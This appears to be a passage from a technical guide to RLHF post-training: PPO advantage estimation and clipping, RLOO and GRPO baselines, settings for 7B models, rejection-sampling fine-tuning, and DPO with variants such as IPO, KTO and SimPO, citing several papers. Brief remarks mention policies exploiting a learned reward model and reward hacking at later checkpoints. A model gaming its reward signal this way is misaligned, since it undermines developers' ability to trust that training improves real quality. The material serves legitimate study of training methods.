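| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Surprise | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.30 |

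After token 2, the critic's prediction fell from 0.5 to 0.2. At λ = 0 the advantage is this change, −0.3, so training would make token 2 less likely. At λ = 1 the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before token 2, which is 0.5, so training would make the token more likely. A low λ makes the advantage more sensitive to the critic's errors, while a high λ makes it more sensitive to the noise in a single sample's outcome.

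At 0.95, a surprise 100 tokens later gets only 0.6% of its full weight, so in a 400-token response the final score affects the early tokens almost entirely through the critic's predictions. The standard formula also includes a discount factor for future rewards, but Lambert explains that nearly all RLHF code sets it to 1, because the score is for the whole response and there is no reason to weight some tokens less.

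The other part of PPO limits how far one batch can move the policy. Sampling is slow, so PPO often makes several updates from the same responses. After the first update, those responses come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling, and maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

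The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10% at sampling. If its advantage is positive, the gradient raises its probability until it passes 12%, at which point the gradient becomes zero. If its advantage is negative, the gradient lowers its probability until it falls below 8%. Clipping removes the gradient only when the probability has passed the limit in the intended direction, so if updates on other tokens have pushed a token with a positive advantage down to 7%, the gradient still raises it.

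At the first update on each batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. With a single update per batch, which Lambert says is common for language models, PPO reduces to the plain policy gradient with a critic, and only the learning rate and the KL penalty limit how far the policy moves.

The critic trains at the same time by minimising the squared error between its prediction and a target, which is a better estimate made by adding the advantage to the old prediction. For token 3 above, the target is 0.79 + 0.2 = 0.99.

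### RLOO and GRPO: the other responses as the baseline

A critic is another 7B model to store and train, and a poor one gives misleading advantage estimates. RLOO and GRPO avoid using a critic by sampling several responses to each prompt and comparing each response's reward with the rewards of the others.

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, subtracts the average reward of the other responses. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. For rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87:

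| Reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO: average of the others | 3.67 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| RLOO advantage | −2.67 | −1.33 | 0 | 4.00 |
| GRPO advantage | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | 1.60 |

The two rows are proportional. RLOO's leave-one-out average is the same as subtracting the group mean and multiplying by K/(K − 1), here 4/3, so the division is the only real difference between the baselines. (Lambert's sample code computes the standard deviation with PyTorch's default, which divides by K − 1 instead of K. The last response then gets 1.39. For a fixed group size this rescales all advantages equally.)

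Now suppose the reward model scores the four responses 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.05. RLOO gives the last response an advantage of 0.04, which hardly changes the weights. GRPO still gives it 1.60, because the standard deviation has shrunk a hundredfold along with the gaps. A learned reward model can't reliably distinguish 2.02 from 2.05, so GRPO makes a full-sized update on what is probably noise. When the KL penalty is in the loss, it is also a hundred times weaker relative to the reward for this group.

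Lambert describes an argument for dividing by the group's standard deviation. With right-or-wrong rewards, if one response in eight is correct, the division raises its advantage from 0.88 to 2.65, which helps the policy learn from its hardest problems. This argument is weaker for a learned reward model, where a small spread more often means that the responses are equally good or that the model can't separate them. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, omits the division, which makes its advantages equal to RLOO's up to a constant. A compromise is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that a group with nearly equal rewards keeps its small advantages.

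RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage, so one false sentence in an answer with three good paragraphs gets the same advantage as the rest. The policy can learn to avoid such errors only by training on many responses with and without them. RLOO usually makes one update per batch and doesn't use a probability ratio, while GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping.

### Settings for a 7B policy

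Most published settings for models of this size come from training on mathematics with automatic answer checks rather than with a learned reward model. *Lecture 4* of Lambert's RLHF course gives ranges for PPO that he calls illustrative. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the settings used to train Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics without a critic. The last column is an untested suggestion for a first run with RLOO or GRPO and a learned reward model.

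| | PPO, learned reward (Lambert) | 8B model, verifiable rewards (Qi and colleagues) | Suggested first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Prompts per batch | 256–1,024 | 128 | 128 |
| Responses per prompt | – | 8 | 8 |
| Sampling temperature | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Use of each batch | 2–6 passes | Mini-batches of 32 prompts | One pass, 1–4 updates |
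| Clip range | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2 down, 0.27 up | 0.2 |
| Response limit (tokens) | – | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Steps | – | – | 200, saving every 25 |

For PPO, Lambert also gives λ = 0.95 and a weight of 0.5 to 1.0 on the critic's loss. The optimiser is normally AdamW, which Zeng and colleagues call the default for every stage from pretraining to alignment.

Batch size probably deserves more attention than the other settings. Lambert says that gradient noise is orders of magnitude higher in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, and that larger batches stabilise a run more than most tuning does. The noise falls with the square root of the number of responses in the batch, so halving the noise takes four times as many responses. A batch of 128 prompts with eight responses each has 1,024 responses, and 200 steps at that size use 25,600 prompts.

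Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 draws responses from the same distribution that the loss uses. Much lower temperatures make the responses in a group nearly identical, and much higher ones make many of them malformed.

Several habits from verifiable rewards may not carry over:

- **Long runs.** Extra steps are mostly harmless with automatic checks, but with a learned reward model they lead to overoptimisation.
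- **No KL penalty.** Many reasoning recipes turn it off, as Olmo 3's did, but a run with a learned reward model should keep it.
- **A higher upper clip limit.** DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, introduced this so that rare tokens could gain probability faster. Such tokens may lead to a new solution, but with a learned reward model they may also lead to a new exploit.
- **Many updates per batch.** DAPO makes 16. Tülu 3, whose reinforcement learning stage also used verifiable rewards, made four passes at 8B and 70B but only one at 405B, to keep training stable.
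- **Dropping uninformative groups.** DAPO removes prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong. Learned scores almost never tie, so a team would have to set a minimum spread instead.

### Implementation details that change results

**Responses cut off by the length limit.** The reward model was trained on finished responses, so its scores for unfinished ones are unpredictable. The usual remedy is to score only responses that end with the end-of-sequence token and give the rest a fixed penalty. The size of the penalty matters with GRPO. Suppose three finished responses score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and a fourth hits the limit. With a penalty of −10, the finished responses get advantages of 0.51, 0.58 and 0.64, which are so close that the policy learns little except to finish. With a penalty of −1, they get 0.11, 0.55 and 0.99. The penalty should be a little below the usual range of scores.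 If more than a few per cent of responses hit the limit, raising the limit is better than penalising them.

**Normalising rewards and advantages.** Many PPO implementations also whiten the advantages, shifting and scaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the batch. This keeps a batch with unusually high or low rewards from causing an outsized update. The mean and standard deviation must be computed without padding and prompt tokens.

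**Starting the critic.** InstructGPT and Tülu 3 both initialised the critic from the reward model, so its predictions started near the actual rewards. Starting from the SFT checkpoint with a random output head is simpler, but the first advantages are mostly noise, so some teams train the critic alone for a while before updating the policy. If the scores are normalised, a critic initialised from the reward model needs the same normalisation applied to its output. For example, if the code subtracts a mean of 4.2 from every score but the critic still predicts raw scores, the last token's advantage will at first be about 4.2 too low. At λ = 0.95 the error shrinks by 5% with each token further back, so it mostly affects the ends of responses and discourages the policy from finishing them.

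**Averaging the loss.** A batch with one response of 100 tokens and another of 400 shows the options:

| Method | Weight per token, short response | Weight per token, long response |
|---|---|---|
| Average within each response, then across responses (standard GRPO) | 0.0050 | 0.00125 |
| Average over all tokens (DAPO) | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Divide by a fixed length, here 1,000 (Dr. GRPO) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

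The standard method pushes each token in a good short response four times as hard as a token in a good long one, which favours brevity. Among bad responses, it penalises each token in the long one less, which favours length. Averaging over all tokens removes this imbalance but gives long responses more influence on the update. Using a fixed divisor has both effects and also keeps a token's weight independent of the rest of the batch.

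The code may not do what the configuration file specifies. When a batch doesn't fit in memory, the code splits it and adds up the gradients from the pieces. If the two responses above land in separate pieces and each piece averages over its own tokens, they get the standard GRPO weighting despite the setting. Dividing by the token count of the full batch fixes this.

**The lag between sampling and updating.** Alternating between generating responses and training on them leaves GPUs idle, so many systems run the two on separate GPUs and periodically copy the new weights across. The responses then come from weights that are one or more updates old. Lambert considers a small lag usually fine. Even with identical weights, the sampling and training software give the same token different probabilities because they round numbers differently. A common correction multiplies each token's loss by the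 ratio of its probability in the training software to its probability in the sampling software, capped at about 2. Lambert says that the main open-source frameworks have adopted this correction, and that it matters most for reasoning traces thousands of tokens long.

Some mistakes produce no error message, such as including prompt tokens in the loss or attaching the score to the last padding position instead of the last generated token. It helps to print the ratios of current to stored probabilities, which should be very close to 1 before the first update on a batch and spread out afterwards. If they never change, the code is probably reusing the stored probabilities as the current ones.

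### Does clipping block the wrong updates?

Qi and colleagues argue that the probability ratio is a poor measure of how far an update moves the policy. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100 and clipping blocks any further increase, although the probability has risen by only about one percentage point. If another token's probability falls from 99% to 80%, the ratio is 0.81, which is within the usual limit, although the probability has fallen by 19 points.

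Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), changes only this test. It blocks an update when the token's probability has already moved in the intended direction and the distribution over next tokens has changed by more than a threshold. The simplest version measures the change in the sampled token's own probability, which takes almost no compute. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens as well gave similar results.

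The theory behind this uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the next-token probabilities. For responses of up to $T$ tokens, rewards no larger than $\xi$ in size and a total variation of at most $D$ at every token, the true improvement is at least the estimated improvement minus $2\xi T(T-1)D^2$. With $T = 400$ and $D = 0.001$, the deduction is about $0.32\xi$, so small changes add up over a long response. But most of the large experiments used a threshold of 0.2, where the deduction is thousands of times larger than any possible reward, so the theorem gives a reason to measure divergence but does not justify that threshold.

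The threshold also weakens half of the argument. The change in a token's probability equals its original probability times the ratio's distance from 1, so it can never exceed that distance. A threshold of 0.2 therefore never blocks a decrease that ordinary clipping at 0.2 would allow, including the fall from 99% to 80%. DPPO's advantage in those runs probably came from giving rare tokens more freedom. In a separate test on a 1.7B model, removing the clip limits only for tokens with a probability below 10% made training considerably faster, which supports this explanation.

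The stability experiments used a 1.5B model and 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. Training with no limit on updates eventually collapsed, despite the very low learning rates typical of this work. Training also collapsed when the ratio was measured from probabilities recomputed by the training software instead of those recorded at sampling. Blocking at most 0.5% of updates prevented the collapse. The blocked updates had cut a token's probability by more than 50 percentage points in a response with a negative advantage. The capped correction that Lambert recommends made the instability worse. These runs used low-precision arithmetic to provoke instability and allowed responses of thousands of tokens, so a run with short chat responses may never have the problem. If one becomes unstable, measuring ratios from the recorded sampling probabilities is an easy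 first fix. It also avoids the recomputation, which Qi and colleagues put at about 25% of training cost.

The experiments closest to preference training used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model from the generation before Skywork-Reward-V2. DPPO raised the reward faster and further than GRPO, both for Gemma-2-9B-It on UltraFeedback prompts and for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HH-RLHF prompts. This proxy reward is the only result for these runs, and it would also rise faster if the policy were exploiting the reward model faster.

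Another run trained the Qwen model on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Proxy reward, step 150 | Proxy reward, step 450 | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters or tokens as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 69.4 | 59.4 | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 45.2 | 72.2 | 77.1 | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 70.3 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 2,003 |

The win rates are from step 150. Later checkpoints had higher proxy rewards but did worse on AlpacaEval, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. DPPO's proxy reward still rose by 19 points over those 300 steps.

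At step 150, DPPO had a clear lead in raw win rate and a smaller one after length control, but it had also optimised further than GRPO in the same number of steps. GRPO might have caught up with more steps or a higher learning rate. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show whether DPPO finds better responses or only reaches equally good ones in fewer steps. Standard clipping with few updates per batch is adequate for a first run with a learned reward model, since faster optimisation helps little when the best checkpoint comes within the first 150 steps.

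### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

A team can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the SFT checkpoint generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the team fine-tunes the checkpoint on the best ones with the ordinary SFT loss. This adds a training stage to best-of-N sampling and needs no critic, probability ratios or advantage estimates. The team can then repeat the process with the new model.

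With 10,000 prompts and 16 responses to each, the safest rule is to keep the best response to each prompt. Keeping the 10,000 highest-scoring responses overall is riskier because reward scores aren't comparable across prompts. If one prompt's responses score 5, 6, 7 and 8 and another's score 0, 1, 2 and 3, an overall ranking selects all of the first prompt's responses before any of the second's, and may leave the second prompt out of the training set.

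Lambert notes that developers haven't published clear settings for the fine-tuning stage, and that these settings probably differ somewhat from those of the original SFT. A lower learning rate and a single epoch are reasonable starting points. Sorting responses by length before scoring reduces the computation wasted on padding.

The method's main weakness is that it learns nothing from bad responses. It also imitates the best response to a prompt even when all 16 are poor, whereas RLOO would give the less poor ones only a small advantage. However, it is hard to over-optimise by accident, because a policy that perfectly reproduced best-of-16 would have a KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats from the checkpoint, though repeated rounds add to that.

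Lambert's companion code pairs each run with a control that trains on the same number of randomly chosen responses. The control matters because further training on a model's own output can change benchmark scores by itself. If training on the selected responses works no better than training on the random ones, the reward model isn't giving a useful signal on those prompts, and PPO or GRPO would optimise against the same scores.

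## Training directly on preference pairs: DPO and its variants

Unlike rejection-sampling fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model and learns from both the preferred and the rejected response in each pair. It generates no text during training, so it runs much like SFT with a different loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives that loss from the KL-penalised objective that PPO and GRPO optimise.

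### From the optimal policy to a loss

As shown earlier, the optimal policy for that objective is $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

In the earlier three-response example with β = 1, the optimal policy's log-ratios to the reference model are −0.65 for A, 0.35 for B and 1.35 for C. These are the rewards 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by $\log Z = 0.65$.

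We can't compute $Z(x)$ for a real prompt, but Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses. It cancels, leaving

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The last step is to put the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and make the observed labels as probable as possible. If $g$ is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's, the loss on a pair is

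$$L = -\log\sigma(\beta g), \qquad g = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's pairwise loss, with β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probabilities as the score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function differs from one of this form by a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, so writing rewards this way loses no generality.

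The gradient is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Each update raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight $\sigma(-\beta g)$ that shrinks as the gap grows. Here is one pair at three points in training, with β = 0.1:

| | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap $g$ | Loss | Weight |
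|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (policy = reference) | −120 | −100 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Midway | −118 | −106 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Late | −125 | −135 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Midway, DPO already counts the pair as correctly ranked, although the policy still gives the rejected response far more probability than the chosen one. This happens because the loss measures how much the probabilities have changed from the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate, because pairs already ranked correctly kept influencing the updates as strongly as the others.

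### What β controls, and why it doesn't fix the KL divergence

In DPO, β sets how large the gap must be before a pair contributes little to the gradient. At β = 0.1, a gap of 30 nats cuts the pair's weight to 0.05. At β = 0.01, the same gap leaves the weight at 0.43, so training continues to widen it. β also multiplies the whole gradient, but this matters less because AdamW largely rescales gradients to a common size. A lower β therefore usually moves the policy further.

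A model trained with DPO can move too far from its reference model when β is small. Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B at seven values of β from 0.2 to 0.002, with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. Average benchmark scores peaked near β = 0.02 and fell sharply at lower values. At 0.002, the model lost almost all of its ability.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. That is true of the exact solution, but training on a finite set of pairs leaves the KL divergence open. Suppose the only pair for the three-response prompt puts B above A, and C appears in no pair:

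| | A (rejected) | B (chosen) | C (in no pair) | Gap $g$ | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| One trained policy | 3% | 92% | 5% | 4 | 0.80 |
| Another trained policy | 0.4% | 11% | 88% | 4 | 2.39 |

Both trained policies have the same DPO loss at every β, but one has three times the KL divergence of the other. This can happen because KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, which DPO never samples.

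Most pairs also have only one label. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it for any β. How far the policy moves from the reference model then depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as much as on β. Checking a KL budget therefore requires sampling from the trained policy and measuring the divergence.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

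Training can lower the loss while making the chosen response less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. In the first table, the chosen response's log-probability ends 5 nats below where it started, which makes the response about 150 times less likely. In the second, B's probability falls from 35% to 11% while the loss also falls, and the difference goes to a response that nobody judged.

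This happens partly because probabilities cannot exceed 1. A token that already has a 90% probability can gain at most about 0.1 nats of log-probability, but it can lose any amount. It is therefore often easier to widen the gap by lowering the probability of the rejected response than by raising that of the chosen one.

The chosen response's likelihood can also fall because the two responses share much of their content. Dutulescu and colleagues note that this is especially likely when the pair differs in only a few tokens. If two solutions to a mathematics problem open identically, the updates on the shared opening cancel. After the first difference, the solutions continue with similar words in slightly different contexts, and an update that makes those words less likely in the rejected solution tends to make them less likely in the chosen one too.

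A common remedy is to add the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on losses that compare several good and bad responses to a prompt at once. Without the SFT term, the log-ratios of the chosen responses fell substantially, and some runs collapsed after early gains. Adding the term largely prevented the fall and raised benchmark scores. With ordinary DPO on a 4B model, it raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 43.5 to 45.7.

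The SFT term makes sense only if the chosen responses are worth imitating. They were in Leng and colleagues' data, where fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B on the good responses alone raised its average score from 39.0 to 42.7. But in the Olmo 3 experiment described earlier, training the model to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses made it worse, and those responses helped only as the preferred half of a pair. For pairs like those, lowering the learning rate is a safer first step than adding the SFT term.

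Dutulescu and colleagues tried to address the cause with GAW-PO, which compares the gradient of each rejected token with the gradient of good responses and reduces the penalty on tokens whose removal would work against those responses. The formula limits weights to between 0.27 and 0.73, so it reduces the penalty on every rejected token. Uniform or random weights with the same mean did worse, which suggests that the choice of tokens also matters.

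At the usual β of 0.1, GAW-PO scored 42.0 and DPO scored 41.0. At β = 0.002, where DPO collapsed, GAW-PO scored 47.8, above DPO's best result at any β. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, but a team can reuse the weights in every run on the same pairs.

### Length-normalised DPO and its large β

As the section on preference data showed, when the chosen response is longer, standard DPO can widen the gap just by raising the log-ratio of every token equally. Length-normalised DPO prevents this by dividing each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

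$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

An equal rise on every token now raises both averages by the same amount and leaves the loss unchanged.

Because the normalised loss uses per-token averages, its β is much larger. For a 500-token response, a β of 5 applied to the average is equivalent to 5/500 = 0.01 applied to the sum. The equivalent is 0.05 for 100 tokens and 0.0025 for 2,000 tokens. If a pair's responses differ in length, each token in the shorter one gets more weight in the gradient.

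The Olmo models use this form. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports training a 7B successor to Olmo 3 for one epoch on 259,922 pairs, with the same β of 5 and learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ as Olmo 3's Instruct model. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses a β of 5 for OLMo 2 7B and states that the log-ratio is an average.

The conversion roughly agrees with results from two groups that trained on Olmo 3's preference pairs with the standard summed loss. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, got their best overall results with Qwen3 models at β = 0.01, and Dutulescu and colleagues found the best value near 0.02. A normalised β of 5 converts to these values at response lengths of 500 and 250 tokens, which are plausible. The agreement is only rough because the learning rates differed and 0.01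 was the lowest value that Mahadik and colleagues tried.

Copying a β without checking which loss it was set for can easily ruin a run. Olmo 3's β of 5 is for a length-normalized loss. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) retrained Olmo 3 7B through all three post-training stages in *WildTrace*, but they print the summed formula. Using a β of 5 in that formula makes the coefficient 500 times too large for a 500-token response. A gap of less than one nat between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses is then enough to bring the loss close to zero, so the model barely learns.

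### How much the settings matter

Published learning rates for DPO on 7B and 8B models vary by a factor of 100. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) uses 1 × 10⁻⁷ for Mistral 7B, while Dutulescu and colleagues use 1 × 10⁻⁵. Mahadik and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on how much the learning rate matters.

They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters on Olmo 3's SFT data, then trained them with standard DPO on 258,622 of Olmo 3's preference pairs. Each run made one pass through the pairs in batches of 128, or about 2,031 updates. They trained every model with all nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three β values (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). The larger models were also trained at lower learning rates, which brought the 8B model to 15 settings. They tested the models on four chat benchmarks scored by a language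 model and seven fixed benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following.

At 4B, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best model should win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO gained only 176 points over the SFT checkpoint. The worst settings therefore left the model well below where it started.

The best settings depended on model size and on the kind of benchmark:

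| Qwen3 model | All benchmarks | Chat benchmarks | Fixed benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, β 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, β 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, β 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, β 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.02 |

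At 8B parameters, the best learning rate for the fixed benchmarks was ten times the best one for chat, so a team that tunes only on knowledge and mathematics tests could pick a learning rate that harms chat.

**Tuning on a small model saves compute but can pick bad settings for a larger one.** On the chat benchmarks, the ranking of the nine shared settings for the 0.6B and 1.7B models ran opposite to the ranking for the three larger models. Applying the 1.7B model's best shared setting to the 4B model gave almost the worst overall result available. Rankings also differed between models of similar size, with a correlation of −0.40 between Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

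**Validation loss is a poor guide to choosing DPO settings.** Mahadik and colleagues scored each choice of settings by its regret, which is 0 for the best setting in the grid and 1 for the worst. Choosing the setting with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs gave an average regret of 0.53 over all benchmarks and 0.62 on chat. Changing β changes the loss itself, which is part of the problem, but comparing only runs with the same β also gave inconsistent results. The share of training pairs that the model ranked correctly was a good predictor of results for the two smallest models but a poor one from 4B upwards. In a separate preliminary search, low validation loss did go with good results on the fixed benchmarks (regret 0.16), but less so on chat (0.39).

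**Settings don't carry over between datasets.** The group reran the nine shared settings on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For the 8B model, the best setting on Olmo 3's pairs was a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01, and the best on UltraFeedback was 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.04. Each was the worst of the nine on the other dataset.

Some of this reversal may come from the length of the runs instead of the content of the pairs. One pass over UltraFeedback takes only 469 updates. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives about 0.002 for both winning runs, so they may have moved the 8B model by similar amounts. The experiment can't separate the effect of run length from the effect of the pairs' content, and the match doesn't hold for the smaller models.

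**Partial runs help predict the final ranking of settings.** After 600 updates, about 30% of the run, the overall ranking correlated with the final one at 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. For the 4B model, the setting that led at that point also finished first. Earlier rankings are less reliable. With the 1.7B model on UltraFeedback, the correlation on chat was 0.08 after 96 updates and 0.72 after 144.

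Each setting had only one training run, so some differences between neighbouring settings may be noise. The best β was in most cases the lowest tested, and the best learning rate on UltraFeedback was always the highest tested, so the optimum may lie outside the range tested. The experiments reported in the paper, including some on Llama models, took 11,849 H100 GPU-hours, of which 8,454 were for training. The fifteen 8B runs on Olmo 3's pairs took about 105 GPU-hours each, and the nine on UltraFeedback took about 19 each.

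### IPO, KTO and SimPO

Each of these variants changes a different part of the DPO loss. On Olmo 3 7B, Dutulescu and colleagues found that the variants' average benchmark scores were within a point of DPO's, so the kind of data a team has is a better reason to pick one than those scores.

**IPO** gives the gap $g$ a finite target. Its loss on a pair is $(g - 1/(2\beta))^2$, so at β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats. The pair in the first table had a gap of 8 midway through training, which DPO would keep widening and IPO would reduce towards 5. The finite target limits overfitting to pairs with a single label, where the DPO loss has no minimum, and gives β more direct control over the gap. IPO still does not constrain responses that appear in no pair.

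**KTO** learns from single responses marked good or bad, such as a product's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Since there is no second response to compare with, it compares each log-ratio with a reference point $z$, an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence. The loss for a good response is

$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\text{log-ratio} - z)\big),$$

and for a bad response the sign inside the brackets flips. With β = 0.1 and $z = 4$, a good response with a log-ratio of 12 has a loss of 0.31. The curve flattens at both ends, so examples that the policy gets badly wrong have little influence. That helps if they are mislabelled and hurts if they are merely hard. Separate weights for good and bad responses can correct for an imbalance, such as ten thumbs up for every thumb down.

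**SimPO** removes the reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the policy and requires the chosen response to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

SimPO aims to train on the quantity that governs generation. In the midway row of the first table, DPO counted the pair as correctly ranked even though the rejected response was still more probable. SimPO would count that pair as wrongly ranked if the two responses were equally long. It also needs no reference log-probabilities, which saves some memory and computation. But its loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point, so only the learning rate and the length of the run limit the drift. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* searched β from 0.3 to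 3.0 and $\gamma$ from 0.4 to 2.0 for its 7B and 8B models, and settled on SimPO learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷.

DPO can also use more than two responses per prompt. Leng and colleagues split 16 responses into a good half and a bad half, then averaged the DPO loss over every pairing of a good response with a bad one. Olmo 3 7B scored 52.0 with this method and 48.5 with DPO on one random pair per prompt. Choosing the best and worst responses as the pair narrowed the difference. Using all 16 responses meant processing eight times as many per prompt as using a single pair, and groups of eight gave most of the benefit.

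### Iterative DPO on fresh pairs

Ordinary DPO trains on pairs collected beforehand, which represent the policy's behaviour less accurately as it changes. Iterative DPO collects new pairs by having the current policy write several responses to each prompt. A reward model, judge or program scores them, and the best and worst become a pair. After a short round of DPO training, the cycle repeats. People usually call the method online DPO when it generates new samples every few updates, and it then differs from RLOO or GRPO mainly in the loss. Generating samples during training takes compute that ordinary DPO avoids, and scoring them usually brings back the weaknesses of a learned reward model.

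A team has to decide whether to keep the original reference model or replace it with the latest policy at the start of each round. Replacing it weakens the KL penalty more than it seems to. If each round reached the exact optimum for the same reward, the policy after $n$ rounds would be

$$\pi_n(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(n\,r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

which is the solution for a single round at β/n. Four rounds at β = 1 end up at the β = 0.25 policy from the three-response example, where the padded answer C had an 88% probability. Keeping the original reference model is the safer default. If a team does replace it, it should still measure KL divergence from the original SFT checkpoint.

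The 4B mathematics result above, where the SFT term raised the average from 43.5 to 45.7, came from online DPO. Leng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own solutions, with a program checking the answers. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone reached 43.1, so online DPO without the SFT term was hardly better. They picked the best checkpoint using the same benchmarks as the final scores. The results show that the method works with checkable answers, but without a comparison to DPO on a fixed set of pairs, we can't tell how much the fresh samples contributed.

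### Tuning DPO for a 7B model

1. **Check the loss.** Find out whether the code sums or averages the log-ratios, and convert any borrowed β using the typical response length. The first batch should have a loss of 0.69, because the policy and the reference model are still identical. Any other value suggests that they use different weights, chat templates or dropout settings.

2. **Fix the other settings.** Length-normalised DPO with one epoch is a reasonable start. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) uses both, with batches of 32. At that batch size, 20,000 pairs give 625 updates.

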